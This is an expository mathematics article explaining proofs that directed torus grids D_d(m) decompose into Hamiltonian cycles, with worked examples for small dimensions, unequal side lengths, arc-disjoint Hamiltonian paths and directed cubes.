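The problem now reduces to the choice in step 2. At each vertex we must choose half of the colours that share a direction, and every colour's total must be a unit.

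### Blocks of identical vertices

On the original ring, the same d colours use the same direction at all m vertices. A split replaces each old vertex x with m new vertices (x, 0), (x, 1), …, (x, m − 1). At all m of them, one set of colours uses the old direction and another uses the new one, because the choice in step 2 depended only on x. The other directions are unchanged. Such a set of m vertices forms a block.

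The next split may make different choices at different vertices of a block, but it also turns each vertex into a new block, so the vertices always come in blocks of m with identical options. Without this repetition, there might be too little freedom to give every colour a suitable total.

Within a block, three different choices are enough. Suppose a block offers five colours p, q, r, s and t, of which we must choose two at each vertex:

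| Vertices of the block | Chosen colours |
|---|---|
| One vertex | p and r |
| Another vertex | q and s |
| The other m − 2 vertices | q and t |

Colours p, r and s are each chosen once, q is chosen m − 1 times and t is chosen m − 2 times. Mod m, their totals are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −2. If we write the choices as the rows of a table, only three different rows occur, so this can be called a three-row selection.

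The same pattern works for any group of at least two colours in a block. We divide the group into pairs, with one triple if the number of colours is odd. In a pair, one colour takes the new direction at one vertex and the other takes it at the remaining m − 1, which gives totals of 1 and −1 modulo m. In a triple, the totals are 1, 1 and −2. If the block has more colours than the group, we use a fixed set of the other colours to make up the number that take the new direction at each vertex. Each colour in that set has total m, which counts as 0, and the colours left out have total 0. There are always enough other colours, because the number needed is half of all the colours minus half of the group, both rounded down, and this never exceeds the number of colours outside the group.

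This already completes the first split, where a single block contains all the colours.

### Fitting the blocks together

In later splits, different blocks contain different colours, and a colour's total is the sum of its contributions from all the blocks. Every colour appears in at least one block, because a colour that never used the direction to be split would never change the corresponding coordinate, so it couldn't be Hamiltonian.

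Park uses a tree to combine the blocks. Park first draws a diagram that links each block to every colour it offers. In each connected part of the diagram, Park keeps just enough links to connect all the colours without forming a loop, and drops any block that is a dead end. Each remaining block then has one colour before it and one or more after it, counting outwards from a chosen starting colour.

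The June proof allows the totals to be any units and uses the Chinese remainder theorem to show that suitable units exist. Park's September proof gets by with totals of ±1 and ±2. On the June tree, the following choices achieve this:

- One block next to the starting colour gives 1, −1 or −2 to that colour and to every colour after the block.
- Any other block with at least two colours after it gives 1, −1 or −2 to each of them and 0 to the colour before it.
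- Any other block with just one colour after it gives 1 to one of its two linked colours and −1 to the other, whichever way round we like.
- Every block outside the tree makes the same choice at all m of its vertices, so it gives 0 to every colour.

When we reach a colour, it has already received 1, −1 or −2 from the block before it, or from the chosen neighbouring block if it is the starting colour. Only blocks with a single colour after them can still change this amount, each by 1 up or down. If the number of such blocks is even, we let their changes cancel. If it is odd, we let all but one cancel and use the last to change 1 to 2, −1 to −2 or −2 to −1. In every case the colour ends up with ±1 or ±2. Either choice in such a block also gives 1 or −1 to the colour after it, as required, so we can move on to the next colours.

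There may be very many blocks, but at most d − 1 of them need different choices at different vertices. Every block in the tree has at least one colour after it, and each of the d − 1 colours other than the starting one comes after exactly one block.

The numbers ±1 are units for every m, and ±2 are units exactly when m is odd. Every split therefore succeeds when m is odd, so D_d(m) has a decomposition for every d ≥ 2 and every odd m ≥ 3. The case m = 3 needs no separate argument. The proof doesn't use the earlier results for dimensions 3, 5 and 7, so a mistake in one of their certificates would not affect the theorem.

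When d = 3 and m is even, no selection makes the first split work. One colour takes the new direction at each vertex of the ring, so the three totals add up to m. Each total must be a unit modulo m and therefore odd, but three odd numbers cannot add up to an even number.

### Three colours and m = 3

The smallest case with two splits is D_3(3). Let colours a, b and c share one direction around the ring 0, 1, 2. Each split chooses one colour at each vertex, since half of 3, rounded down, and half of 2 are both 1.

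In the first split, a takes the new direction at x = 0, b at x = 1 and c at x = 2. Every total is 1. If k is the new coordinate, colour a visits the pairs (x, k) in the order

(0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 0), and back to (0, 0).

All nine vertices appear, as the unit-total lemma predicts, and the other two colours behave in the same way. There are now three blocks, one for each x, and in each of them two colours still share the old direction. The second split makes these choices:

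| Block | Colours available | Chosen at k = 0 | Chosen at k = 1 | Chosen at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | b, c | b | c | c |
| x = 1 | a, c | a | c | c |
| x = 2 | a, b | b | b | b |

Colour a has total 1, colour b has 1 + 3 = 4, and colour c has 2 + 2 = 4. All three totals are 1 mod 3, so they are units. In the tree, the block x = 0 links b to c and the block x = 1 links c to a. The block x = 2 is not in the tree. Each of c's two blocks contributes −1, for a total of −2, which is 1 mod 3.

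Let i be the coordinate that the second split adds and j the one that remains. The ring position x is then the coordinate sum s = i + j + k mod 3, and the two tables of choices turn into a rule for D_3(3):

| Layer | Condition | Colour a raises | Colour b raises | Colour c raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = 0 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | k ≠ 0 | k | j | i |
| s = 1 | k = 0 | i | k | j |
| s = 1 | k ≠ 0 | j | k | i |
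| s = 2 | none | j | i | k |

Each row contains i, j and k once. Following the arcs from 000 gives:

- Colour a: 000, 001, 011, 021, 022, 002, 012, 010, 110, 120, 121, 101, 111, 112, 122, 102, 100, 200, 210, 211, 221, 201, 202, 212, 222, 220, 020, and back to 000.
- Colour b: 000, 100, 101, 201, 211, 212, 012, 022, 020, 120, 220, 221, 021, 001, 002, 102, 112, 110, 210, 010, 011, 111, 121, 122, 222, 202, 200, and back to 000.
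- Colour c: 000, 010, 020, 021, 121, 221, 222, 022, 122, 120, 100, 110, 111, 211, 011, 012, 112, 212, 210, 220, 200, 201, 001, 101, 102, 202, 002, and back to 000.

Each line contains all 27 vertices, and no vertex has the same successor in two lines. For instance, the three colours lead from 121 to 101, 122 and 221.

The return maps give a second check. In every colour, k goes up by 1 at each return to layer 0. Over three returns, i goes up by 1 in colour a and by 4 in each of the others, matching the totals from the second split.

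The same choices work for every odd m. In the first split, a takes the new direction at x = 0, b at x = 1, and c at the other m − 2 vertices. In the second split, the choice is b at k = 0 in block x = 0, a at k = 0 in block x = 1, and c everywhere else in those two blocks. In the other blocks, the choice is always b. The table below gives the totals.

| Colour | First split | Second split | Second split mod m |
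|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | m(m − 2) + 1 | 1 |
| c | m − 2 | 2(m − 1) | −2 |

With b, a and c as colours 0, 1 and 2, the resulting rule agrees row by row with the rule for odd m that Park had reached in March by five two-colour exchanges. The rule fails for even m at the first split, where colour c has total m − 2. That total is even, so colour c has already broken into two cycles before the third coordinate appears.

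## Every dimension for even m

When d = 3 and m is even, coordinate splitting fails at the first step. In June, Park listed as open a theorem for even m in all dimensions. The September proof keeps the splitting method but first establishes exactly when a split can succeed, which settles every even dimension. For odd dimensions from 7 upwards, the proof starts with one cycle too many and removes it at the end.

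### The parity condition

A split succeeds if every colour's total is a unit mod m, so when m is even, every total must be odd. But each block has m vertices, and the same number of colours take the new direction at each vertex, so each block contributes an even number of choices.

We link two colours if they share a block for the direction we want to split. A group consists of all the colours connected by these links. The totals of the colours in a group add up to the number of choices in its blocks, which is even. Each total must be odd, so every group must contain an even number of colours. If a colour consists of several cycles, each cycle needs its own unit total, so we have to count cycles instead of colours.

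At the start, all d colours share one direction around a ring of m vertices, which form a single block.

- For d = 2, one colour takes the new direction at one vertex and the other takes it at the remaining m − 1. Both totals are units for every m, and the result is the two-dimensional rule with its single special layer.
- For d = 3, the only group contains three colours, so the first split is impossible.

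In general, an even dimension meets the condition at the start and an odd dimension does not.

Park proves that the condition is also sufficient, using only pairs, which contribute 1 to one cycle and −1 to the other mod m. The triples from the odd case don't work here because −2 is not a unit mod m when m is even.

Park uses a tree that connects the cycles of a group through their blocks. Starting from the ends of the tree, Park chooses pairs along it so that every cycle belongs to an odd number of pairs. The last cycle meets this condition exactly when the group has an even number of cycles. Park then follows an Euler circuit, a closed route that uses every link once, to decide which member of each pair gets the 1. As a result, every cycle has a total of 1 or −1.

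### Keeping the groups even

A successful split can make the next one impossible. Suppose six colours, numbered 0 to 5, share a direction around the ring, and three of them take the new direction at each vertex. The table shows two ways to choose those three.

| Ring vertex | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 3, 4 |
| x = 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| All others | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |

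In both columns, colours 0, 2 and 4 have total 1 and the others have total m − 1, so this split succeeds with either choice. After the first choice, colours 0, 2 and 4 never share a block of the new direction with colours 1, 3 and 5, so the colours form two groups of three and the next split of that direction fails. After the second choice, colour 3 links the sets at x = 0 and x = 2, and colours 1 and 5 link those at x = 1 and x = 2, so all six colours stay in one group. The same is true of the old direction.

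Park always arranges the pairs so that the sets chosen within a block overlap in this way, and so do the sets left behind. All m new blocks that come from an old block then belong to the same group, so each group has an even number of blocks. Each cycle appears in an odd number of these blocks, but the total number of appearances is even. The group therefore has an even number of cycles, and the next split is possible.

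Splitting gives a decomposition of D_d(m) for every even d and every even m ≥ 4, without requiring a three-dimensional one. The product argument also covers d = 4, but for d = 6 it needs a three-dimensional decomposition.

### A rule for four dimensions

For d = 4, the splits lead to a rule short enough to write out. In it, i, j, k and l are the coordinates, and s is their sum mod m.

| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises | Colour 3 raises |
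|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = l = 0 | j | l | k | i |
| s = 0 | k + l = 0, l ≠ 0 | i | l | k | j |
| s = 0 | k + l ≠ 0 | i | k | l | j |
| s = 1 | k = l = 0 | k | j | i | l |
| s = 1 | k + l = 0, l ≠ 0 | k | i | j | l |
| s = 1 | k + l ≠ 0 | l | i | j | k |
| All others | none | l | j | k | i |

The first split separates the steps that raise k or l from those that raise i or j. The second separates l from k, and the third separates j from i. To check the rule, we count how often each colour takes the new direction in each split:

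| Colour | First split, over m vertices | Second split, over m² vertices | Third split, over m³ vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m − 1 | m² − m − 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | m³ − 2m² + 1 |
| 2 | m − 1 | m − 1 | m² − 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | m² − 1 |

Colour 1, for instance, raises k or l only on layer 0, so its first total is 1. Every entry is 1 or −1 mod m, so by the unit-total lemma each colour is a Hamiltonian cycle for both odd and even m. At m = 4, each cycle has 256 vertices.

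### Starting with one cycle too many

When the dimension d is odd, d Hamiltonian cycles, one for each colour, make an odd total. If one colour instead consists of two cycles and the others remain Hamiltonian, the total is d + 1, which is even. The cycle excess is then 1, the smallest value that the sign obstruction allows for an assignment reached by two-colour exchanges.

For odd d ≥ 7, Park begins such an assignment in three coordinates, where several colours still share each direction. Colours 0, 1 and 2 use each direction once at every vertex. The remaining colours are helpers, an even number of them and at least four. For d = 7, the assignment is as follows, with s = i + j + k mod m:

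| Vertices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, k = 0 | k | j | i | i | k | k | j |
| s = 0, k ≠ 0 | k | j | i | j | k | k | i |
| s = 1, k = 0 | i | k | j | k | j | i | k |
| s = 1, k = 1 | i | k | j | k | i | j | k |
| s = 1, k ≥ 2 | j | k | i | k | i | j | k |
| s = 2, k = 0 | j | i | k | k | k | j | i |
| All others | i | j | k | k | k | j | i |

In every row, two colours raise i, two raise j and three raise k.

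In colour 2, k falls by 2 at each return to layer 0. Like colour 1 of Reitbauer's rule, colour 2 therefore splits into an even half and an odd half, here according to the parity of k on layer 0. Each half is a single cycle of length m³/2. In every other colour, k changes by 1 or −1 at each return and j changes by 1 or −1 over m returns. Each of these six colours is a Hamiltonian cycle, so with the two cycles of colour 2 there are eight in all.

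There are eight cycles in total, and each group must contain an even number of them. For each of directions i and k, all eight cycles form one group. For direction j, the even half of colour 2 forms a group with colour 4, and the other six cycles form a second group. In dimension 9, the groups for direction j have four, four and two cycles. From dimension 11 onwards, each direction has only one group.

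We can now split until every direction has one colour at each vertex. In dimension 7 this takes four splits, and the numbers of colours that share each direction change as follows:

Splitting one part into two at each step reduces the sum 2 + 2 + 3 to seven 1s: 2 + 2 + 3 → 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 → 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 → 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 → 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

Each split turns every cycle into one longer cycle. For m = 4, the splits lead to D_7(4) with six cycles of length 16,384 and two of length 8,192. The two shorter cycles are both in colour 2, and the remaining step is to join them into one.

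### The exchange among three colours

In three coordinates, colours 0, 1 and 2 together use each arc of D_3(m) once, so any decomposition of D_3(m) can replace them without affecting the helpers. For this repair, Park uses the symmetric construction for even m, with its special layer moved to layer 1, its centre shifted, and colours 1 and 2 swapped.

This replacement changes all three colours at once, as the sign obstruction requires. Some vertices keep their old directions:

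| Layer | Vertices unchanged | Vertices changed | Changed at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m² | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3m − 7 | m² − 3m + 7 | 11 |
| 2 | m | m² − m | 12 |
| 3 to m − 1 | 0 | m²(m − 3) | 16 |
| All | m² + 4m − 7 | m³ − m² − 4m + 7 | 39 |

The exchange works before any splits, but we need to make it after them, when the digraph has d dimensions. If we made it first, we would have an odd number of cycles again, and the splits would fail. So the splits have to leave the exchange possible.

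### How the splits preserve the exchange

Mark the vertices at which the exchange changes directions. Suppose a colour's path visits every marked vertex. When it reaches one after the exchange, it continues along the old path from some marked vertex, possibly a different one, until it meets the next mark. The number of cycles after the exchange therefore depends on the order in which the old path visited the marks, but not on the lengths of the stretches between them. (Any old cycle without a mark simply stays as it is.)

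A split replaces each vertex with m copies, numbered from 0 to m − 1 by a new coordinate z. We keep the marks only on the copies with z = 0. The exchange has the same effect only if the path visits these marked copies in the same order as it visited the marked vertices before the split.

This isn't automatic. A cycle with 12 vertices, numbered 0 to 11 in order and marked at 0, 4 and 8, has 48 vertices after the split when m = 4. For this cycle, the table compares two sets of vertices at which the colour could take the new direction. The second set is an example of Park's.

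| New direction taken at | Steps at which the path meets the marked copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 at step 0, 4 at step 40, 8 at step 44 |
| 1, 5, 9, 10 and 11 | 0 at step 0, 8 at step 32, 4 at step 40 |

Both totals are 1 mod 4, so the colour stays a single cycle in both cases. But the second split reverses the order of the marks. Suppose the exchange makes the path continue from 0 as it used to from 4, from 4 as it used to from 8, and from 8 as it used to from 0. With the marks in their original order, the new path goes from 0 to 8, then to 4, and back to 0. In the reversed order, the old path leads from 4 to 0, so the new path from 0 returns to 0 without reaching 4 or 8. The same happens at the other two marks, so the exchange produces three cycles instead of one.

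The first split is safe because the colour takes the new direction only between two successive marks, 0 and 4. The path leaves 0 with z = 0 and reaches 4 with z = 1. It goes around the old cycle three more times, raising z by 1 each time, and reaches 4 with z = 0. It then continues to 8 and back to 0 without changing z. The stretch from 0 to 4 is now 36 steps longer, and the others are unchanged.

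Park proves that this works in general. If a colour takes the new direction only within one stretch between marks, and its total is a unit, the marked copies stay in the same order and one stretch grows by m − 1 trips around the old cycle.

The first split in dimension 7 divides direction i, and its blocks are the sets of m vertices with the same s and k. In this split, each of the four cycles in colours 0, 1 and 2 takes the new direction at exactly one vertex.

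| Cycle | Takes the new direction at (i, j, k) | Helper that takes it in the rest of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Colour 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 5 |
| Colour 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| Colour 2, even half | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Colour 2, odd half | (0, m − 2, 3) | 4 |

In every other block, the helper that raises i takes the new direction at all m vertices. The four cycles have total 1 and the helpers have total −1 mod m, so every total is a unit. Park placed the symmetric construction so that the exchange leaves all four listed vertices unchanged. Each of these vertices therefore lies strictly between two marks on its cycle.

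After this split, z = 0 throughout every stretch of these cycles except the one that grew, so all their vertices with z ≠ 0 lie in that stretch. At the next split, we let colours 0, 1 and 2 take the new direction only at vertices with z ≠ 0. The vertices where they do so all lie in the long stretch, which grows again and then contains every vertex whose newest coordinate is not 0. The same argument applies to each later split.

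This extra restriction is compatible with the parity condition. At any vertex, at most one of the three colours uses a given direction, so in each block at most one cycle has to avoid the new direction at one of the block's m vertices. Park's pairs can always satisfy that while keeping the totals at 1 or −1.

### Why the number of changed vertices does not grow

Each split makes m copies of every vertex, but the exchange uses only one copy of each mark. For d = 7 and m = 4, the final exchange takes place at the vertices

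(i, 0, j, 0, k, 0, 0),

where (i, j, k) is one of the 39 marked vertices of D_3(4). It turns the four cycles in colours 0, 1 and 2 into three Hamiltonian cycles. The four helpers are already Hamiltonian and keep all their arcs, so D_7(4) has its seven cycles.

The exchange changes 39 of the 16,384 vertices of D_7(4) and 39 of the 262,144 vertices of D_9(4). It can change so few because the splits have already joined most of the cycles. In the obvious assignment, each colour of D_7(4) has 4,096 cycles, and Park shows that joining them requires changing that colour at 4,096 or more vertices.

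### Dimensions 3 and 5

For d = 3, there are no helpers, and the symmetric construction is itself the decomposition for every even m ≥ 4.

For d = 5, there would be only two helpers for the three directions at a vertex, so some direction would have no helper to share it with colours 0, 1 and 2. Park therefore uses a different construction and leaves open whether a common starting assignment could also cover dimension 5.

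When m ≥ 6, the five-dimensional construction starts with colour c raising coordinate c + t (mod 5) on layer t, for t from 0 to 4. On later layers, colour c raises coordinate c. Each colour's return map therefore adds the same vector to every vertex, so it splits the m⁴ vertices of layer 0 into m³ cycles of length m.

Park joins these cycles by changing directions on selected parts of layers 0, 1 and 2. If we follow a colour back to layer 0, each part corresponds to a set with exactly one vertex from each of that colour's current cycles. The change redirects the colour at these vertices, so that its path passes through m cycles in turn and then returns to the first, joining each group of m cycles into one.

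| Stage | Colour 0 | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 | Colour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | m³ | m³ | m³ | m³ | m³ |
| First change, layer 0 | m² | m² | m² | m³ | m³ |
| Second change, layer 0 | m² | m² | m² | m² | m² |
| Third change, layer 1 | m | m² | m² | m | m |
| Fourth change, layer 1 | m | m | m | m | m |
| Fifth change, layer 2 | 1 | m | 1 | m | m |
| Final change, layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

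Before the final change, the cycle excess is 3(m − 1), which is odd. Two-colour exchanges can't make it even, so the last step has to involve colours 1, 3 and 4 together. It changes directions at 3(m − 1) vertices of a plane in layer 2. Each of the three colours changes at 2m of these vertices, two on each of its m cycles. On each cycle, the old path from either changed vertex leads to the other, so checking the result for a colour only requires following its 2m changed vertices. Park lists their new order for each colour, and each time they form a single cycle.

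For m = 4, there is no layer 4, so Park chooses a different starting assignment on the four layers. The next five changes use the same parts of the layers. After these changes, colours 0 and 1 are Hamiltonian, and colours 2, 3 and 4 have four cycles each. Each of those cycles has 64 vertices on layer 0.

The final change uses the same plane, where each unfinished colour changes at eight marked vertices. In colour 4, each cycle contains two of these marks. In colours 2 and 3, the four cycles contain one, two, two and three marks, so Park also has to work out the order of the three marks that share a cycle. In colour 2, for example, the path meets the second mark after 38 returns and the third after 59, and gets back to the first after 64. Given this order, the marks again form a single cycle in each colour after the exchange, which gives five Hamiltonian cycles of length 1,024.

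### The theorem of September 2026

In the paper dated 17 September 2026, Park proves that D_d(m) has a decomposition into d Hamiltonian cycles for every m ≥ 3 and every d ≥ 2. The proof has five cases:

| m | Dimension d | Starting point | How the proof reaches d Hamiltonian cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, m ≥ 3 | Every d ≥ 2 | d cycles on a ring | Splits with totals ±1 and ±2 |
| Even, m ≥ 4 | Every even d ≥ 2 | d cycles on a ring | Splits with totals ±1 that keep every group even |
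| Even, m ≥ 4 | 3 | Direct rule | One special layer and rotational symmetry |
| Even, m ≥ 4 | 5 | Many short cycles in each colour | Five changes that join cycles, then a three-colour exchange |
| Even, m ≥ 4 | Every odd d ≥ 7 | d + 1 cycles in three coordinates | Splits, then a three-colour exchange at m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices |

The bound m ≥ 3 cannot be lower in a theorem for every dimension, because D_3(2) has no decomposition.

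### How small can the exchange be?

The number of changed vertices does not depend on d, but it grows quickly with m. The exchange alters 39 of the 64 vertices of D_3(4), 163 of the 216 vertices of D_3(6) and 867 of the 1,000 vertices of D_3(10). For large m, it replaces almost the entire three-dimensional assignment to join two cycles.

Park asks for the smallest three-colour exchange that turns the same starting assignment into a decomposition and leaves the four vertices of the first split unchanged. In particular, Park asks whether the number of changed vertices could grow like m² instead of m³. Park's general lower bound is much too weak to answer this, since it requires only two changed vertices for a colour with two cycles.

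Most of the changes in the present exchange are in layers 3 to m − 1, where the old and new directions differ at every vertex. At m = 10, these layers account for 700 of the 867 changes. An exchange with only order m² changes would have to keep the starting assignment at almost all of these vertices. Any reduction in the number of changes at a given m would apply equally in every odd dimension from 7 upwards.

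## Unequal sides, m = 2 and other digraphs

The September theorem covers grids whose sides all have the same length m ≥ 3. If the lengths differ, a decomposition may not exist, and a grid with only two sides may not have even one Hamiltonian cycle.

### Two sides of different lengths

In an a × b grid, x runs mod a, y runs mod b, and each vertex has one arc that raises x and one that raises y. The layers are now given by x + y mod g, where g is the greatest common divisor of a and b.

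Suppose a Hamiltonian cycle raises x at (x, y), moving to (x + 1, y). The only other arc into that vertex comes from (x + 1, y − 1), so the cycle must raise x there too. Repeating this argument covers every vertex of the layer, so the cycle raises the same coordinate throughout each layer.

If the path raises x on p layers and y on the other q, each return to layer 0 adds p to x and q to y. The returns visit the whole layer exactly when p has no factor in common with a and q has none in common with b. (If a prime divides both a and p, it either does not divide b, or divides b and therefore also g and q. In both cases the path returns to its start before visiting the whole layer.) Trotter and Erdös proved in *When the Cartesian product of directed cycles is Hamiltonian* (1978) that the grid has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when g is the sum of two positive numbers p and q that meet these conditions.

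In a decomposition, the second cycle takes the other arc at every vertex. It therefore raises x on q layers and y on p layers, so p and q must each be coprime to both sides. This is Keating's criterion from 1985, which *Hamiltonian decompositions of the wreath product of hamiltonian decomposable digraphs* (2024) states as gcd(ab, pq) = 1.

The 3 × 4 grid has g = 1, so it has only one layer. A Hamiltonian cycle would have to raise the same coordinate at every step, but then it would close after three or four steps. Park also rules out a Hamiltonian cycle by counting. A closed path raises x a multiple of 3 times and y a multiple of 4 times, so it can have 12 steps only if it never raises one of the coordinates.

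For the 3 × 6 grid, g is 3, and p = 2 and q = 1 satisfy the first criterion. Raising x on layers 0 and 1 and y on layer 2 gives the Hamiltonian cycle

00, 10, 20, 21, 01, 11, 12, 22, 02, 03, 13, 23, 24, 04, 14, 15, 25, 05, and back to 00.

The remaining arcs form two cycles of length 9, one of which is 00, 01, 02, 12, 13, 14, 24, 25, 20. No other choice works either, because one of p and q is always 2, which divides 6. The 3 × 6 grid therefore has no decomposition.

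| Sides | g | Hamiltonian cycle | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 1 | No | No |
| 3 × 6 | 3 | Yes, p = 2 and q = 1 | No |
| 3 × 9 | 3 | Yes | Yes, p = 1 and q = 2 |
| 4 × 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes, p = q = 1 |
| 4 × 12 | 4 | Yes, p = 3 and q = 1 | No |
| 880 × 4368 | 16 | No | No |

No decomposition exists when one side is odd and the other is even. The greatest common divisor of the sides is then odd, so either p or q is even and shares the factor 2 with the even side.

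Two even sides usually allow at least one Hamiltonian cycle. If g − 1 is 1 or a prime power, either p = 1 or q = 1 works. Both could fail only if the prime divided both sides and therefore g, which is impossible because it divides g − 1. The first even g this argument doesn't cover is 16, since 15 = 3 × 5. Ruling out 1 + 15 and 15 + 1 requires one side to be divisible by 5 and the other by 3. Ruling out the remaining sums requires a factor of 11 in the first side and factors of 7 and 13 in the second, so the smallest such sides are 880 and 4368. Noguchi and Zamfirescu give this pair in *Non-Hamiltonian Cartesian products of two even dicycles* and prove that there are infinitely many others.

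### Three or more sides

The theorem of Curran and Witte guarantees a Hamiltonian cycle in every directed grid with three or more sides, but no general criterion is known for when such a grid has a Hamiltonian decomposition. If the edges are undirected, every product of cycles has a Hamiltonian decomposition, whatever the cycle lengths.

The counting argument that rules out 3 × 4 does not rule out 3 × 4 × 5. Of three cycles of length 60, two could raise the coordinates 24, 16 and 20 times, and the third could raise them 12, 28 and 20 times. Each number is a multiple of the corresponding side, and each coordinate's total is 60, as required. But these counts don't prove that the cycles exist, and there are no layers to build them from because the three sides have no common factor.

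Some grids with two equal sides are easier. The rule for odd m that Park reached by five exchanges also works on an m × m × n grid if n is a multiple of m and shares no factor with m − 2. Here i and j are taken mod m, and k is taken mod n. The coordinate sum is still well defined mod m, so the grid has m layers and the rule's table of directions applies unchanged. Layer 0 now has mn vertices, one for each pair (i, k), and k is again the clock.

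| Colour | Change in k at each return | Change in i over n returns, mod m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | m − 2 | −2 |

The clock takes all n values in each colour, and every total is a unit mod m, so each colour is a Hamiltonian cycle of length m²n. For m = 3, the condition on m − 2 always holds, so every 3 × 3 × n grid with n divisible by 3 has a decomposition. The 3 × 3 × 6 grid therefore has one, although the 3 × 6 grid does not. The rule also covers 5 × 5 × 10, but not 5 × 5 × 15, where the clock of colour 2 splits into three loops.

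### Two Hamiltonian paths without a common arc

A Hamiltonian path visits every vertex once but need not return to its start. Darijani, Miraftab and Witte Morris (2022), in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles*, proved that every grid with two sides has two such paths with no arc in common, which answered a question Gallian asked in 1985. They proved the same for grids with four or more sides and for many with three.

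Even the 3 × 4 grid has two:

- P: 11, 21, 01, 02, 12, 22, 23, 03, 13, 10, 20, 00.
- Q: 10, 11, 12, 13, 23, 20, 21, 22, 02, 03, 00, 01.

Together they use 22 of the 24 arcs. Neither path can close into a cycle, because no arc leads from its last vertex to its first.

The proof for two sides shows indirectly that disjoint paths exist. It starts from two Hamiltonian paths on N vertices, which may overlap or even be identical. If together they raise one chosen coordinate N − 2, N − 1 or N times, then two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths exist. On the 3 × 4 grid, where N = 12, a Hamiltonian path can raise x 2, 4, 6 or 8 times. P raises it 8 times and Q twice, so the total is 10, which meets the condition.

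Park completed the case of three sides in *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs* (May 2026). If the first two sides form a grid with a Hamiltonian cycle, that cycle can replace both sides, and the theorem for two sides applies. Otherwise, Park stacks shifted copies of two paths, P and Q. One new path alternates between them, following P in the first copy of the grid and Q in the second, and the other alternates starting with Q.

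The copies must fit together at their ends. In the 3 × 4 example, P ends at 00 and Q starts at 10, so lowering x by 1 throughout the next copy puts the start of Q directly above the end of P. The same shift puts the start of P above the end of Q, at 01. The construction therefore works for every 3 × 4 × n grid with n ≥ 2. In general, P and Q may need different shifts, and Park proves that some choice of paths stays disjoint after shifting.

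The same paper proves a more general conjecture by Darijani, Miraftab and Witte Morris. On any finite abelian group, two different non-zero steps that together reach every element give a digraph with two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths. They had already reduced this to two families of digraphs on the numbers mod k:

- In the first family, the steps are a and a + 1. The 3 × 4 grid is an example with k = 12 and steps 3 and 4, if we number the vertex (x, y) as 4x + 3y. Park shows that two Hamiltonian paths always have suitable step counts.
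- In the second, the steps are −a and a + 1, and k is a multiple of 2a + 1. For k = 6 and a = 1, always subtracting 1 gives the Hamiltonian cycle 0, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and always adding 2 gives two cycles, 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5. Moving the arc from 0 to 5 out of the first cycle and using it to join the other two leaves the paths 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 2, 4, 0, 5, 1, 3.

A grid with r sides has too few arcs for more than r arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths. If the sides are equal and at least 3, removing one arc from each cycle of a decomposition gives r paths, which can all start at any chosen vertex. With three or more unequal sides, two paths always exist, but whether more always exist is open. Park notes that stacking more than two paths would require controlling several shifts and pairs of endpoints at once.

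A full decomposition also guarantees that D_d(m) still has a Hamiltonian cycle after any d − 1 arcs are deleted, because each arc lies on only one of the d cycles. Deleting all d arcs out of one vertex leaves no Hamiltonian cycle, so the guarantee can't be extended to d arcs.

### Sides of length 2

D_d(2) is the d-dimensional cube with an arc in each direction along every edge. It has no decomposition for d = 3, but that case is not typical.

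For even d, a decomposition can be obtained from one of the undirected cube. *A Highly Symmetric Hamilton Decomposition for Hypercubes* (Bouya, Mahmoodian and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Ringel decomposed this cube into Hamiltonian cycles in 1954 for every d that is a power of two, and that Aubert and Schneider extended the result to every even d in 1982. An undirected decomposition has d/2 cycles, and following each in both directions gives the d directed cycles needed for D_d(2). The September theorem gives another proof, because D_2(2) and D_b(4) both have decompositions and the product argument combines them into a decomposition of D_2b(2).

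For odd d, the ordinary cube has an odd number of edges at each vertex, so it does not split into cycles. The directed cube may still do so. For d = 5, one Hamiltonian cycle is

The cycle visits 00000, 01000, 01100, 01110, 11110, 11100, 10100, 00100, 00101, 01101, 01001, 00001, 00011, 00010, 01010, 01011, 11011, 11010, 11000, 11001, 11101, 10101, 10111, 11111, 01111, 00111, 00110, 10110, 10010, 10011, 10001, and 10000, then returns to 00000.

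Rotating the five digits gives four more cycles, and no two of the five cycles share an arc. Among the five vertices with a single 1, the original cycle leaves 10000 by changing the 1 itself, and leaves 01000, 00100, 00010 and 00001 by changing the digit 1, 2, 3 and 4 places to the right of the 1, respectively, wrapping around at the end. These distances are all different, so the five cycles leave any one of these vertices along five different arcs. The same holds for each of the other five sets of vertices that are rotations of one another. Rotation leaves 00000 and 11111 unchanged, so the five cycles change different digits there. The five cycles therefore form a decomposition of D_5(2).

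Combined with the September theorem for m = 32, this also gives a decomposition whenever d is a multiple of 5. Stong's *Hamilton decompositions of directed cubes and products* (2006) appears to settle every odd d ≥ 5, which would leave d = 3 as the only exception at m = 2.

### Products of more general digraphs

The September theorem also applies to products of digraphs other than single cycles. Park shows that if d digraphs each have n ≥ 3 vertices and each split into r Hamiltonian cycles, then their product splits into dr Hamiltonian cycles. A vertex of the product is a list of d vertices, one from each digraph, and an arc changes one entry of the list by following an arc in that entry's digraph.

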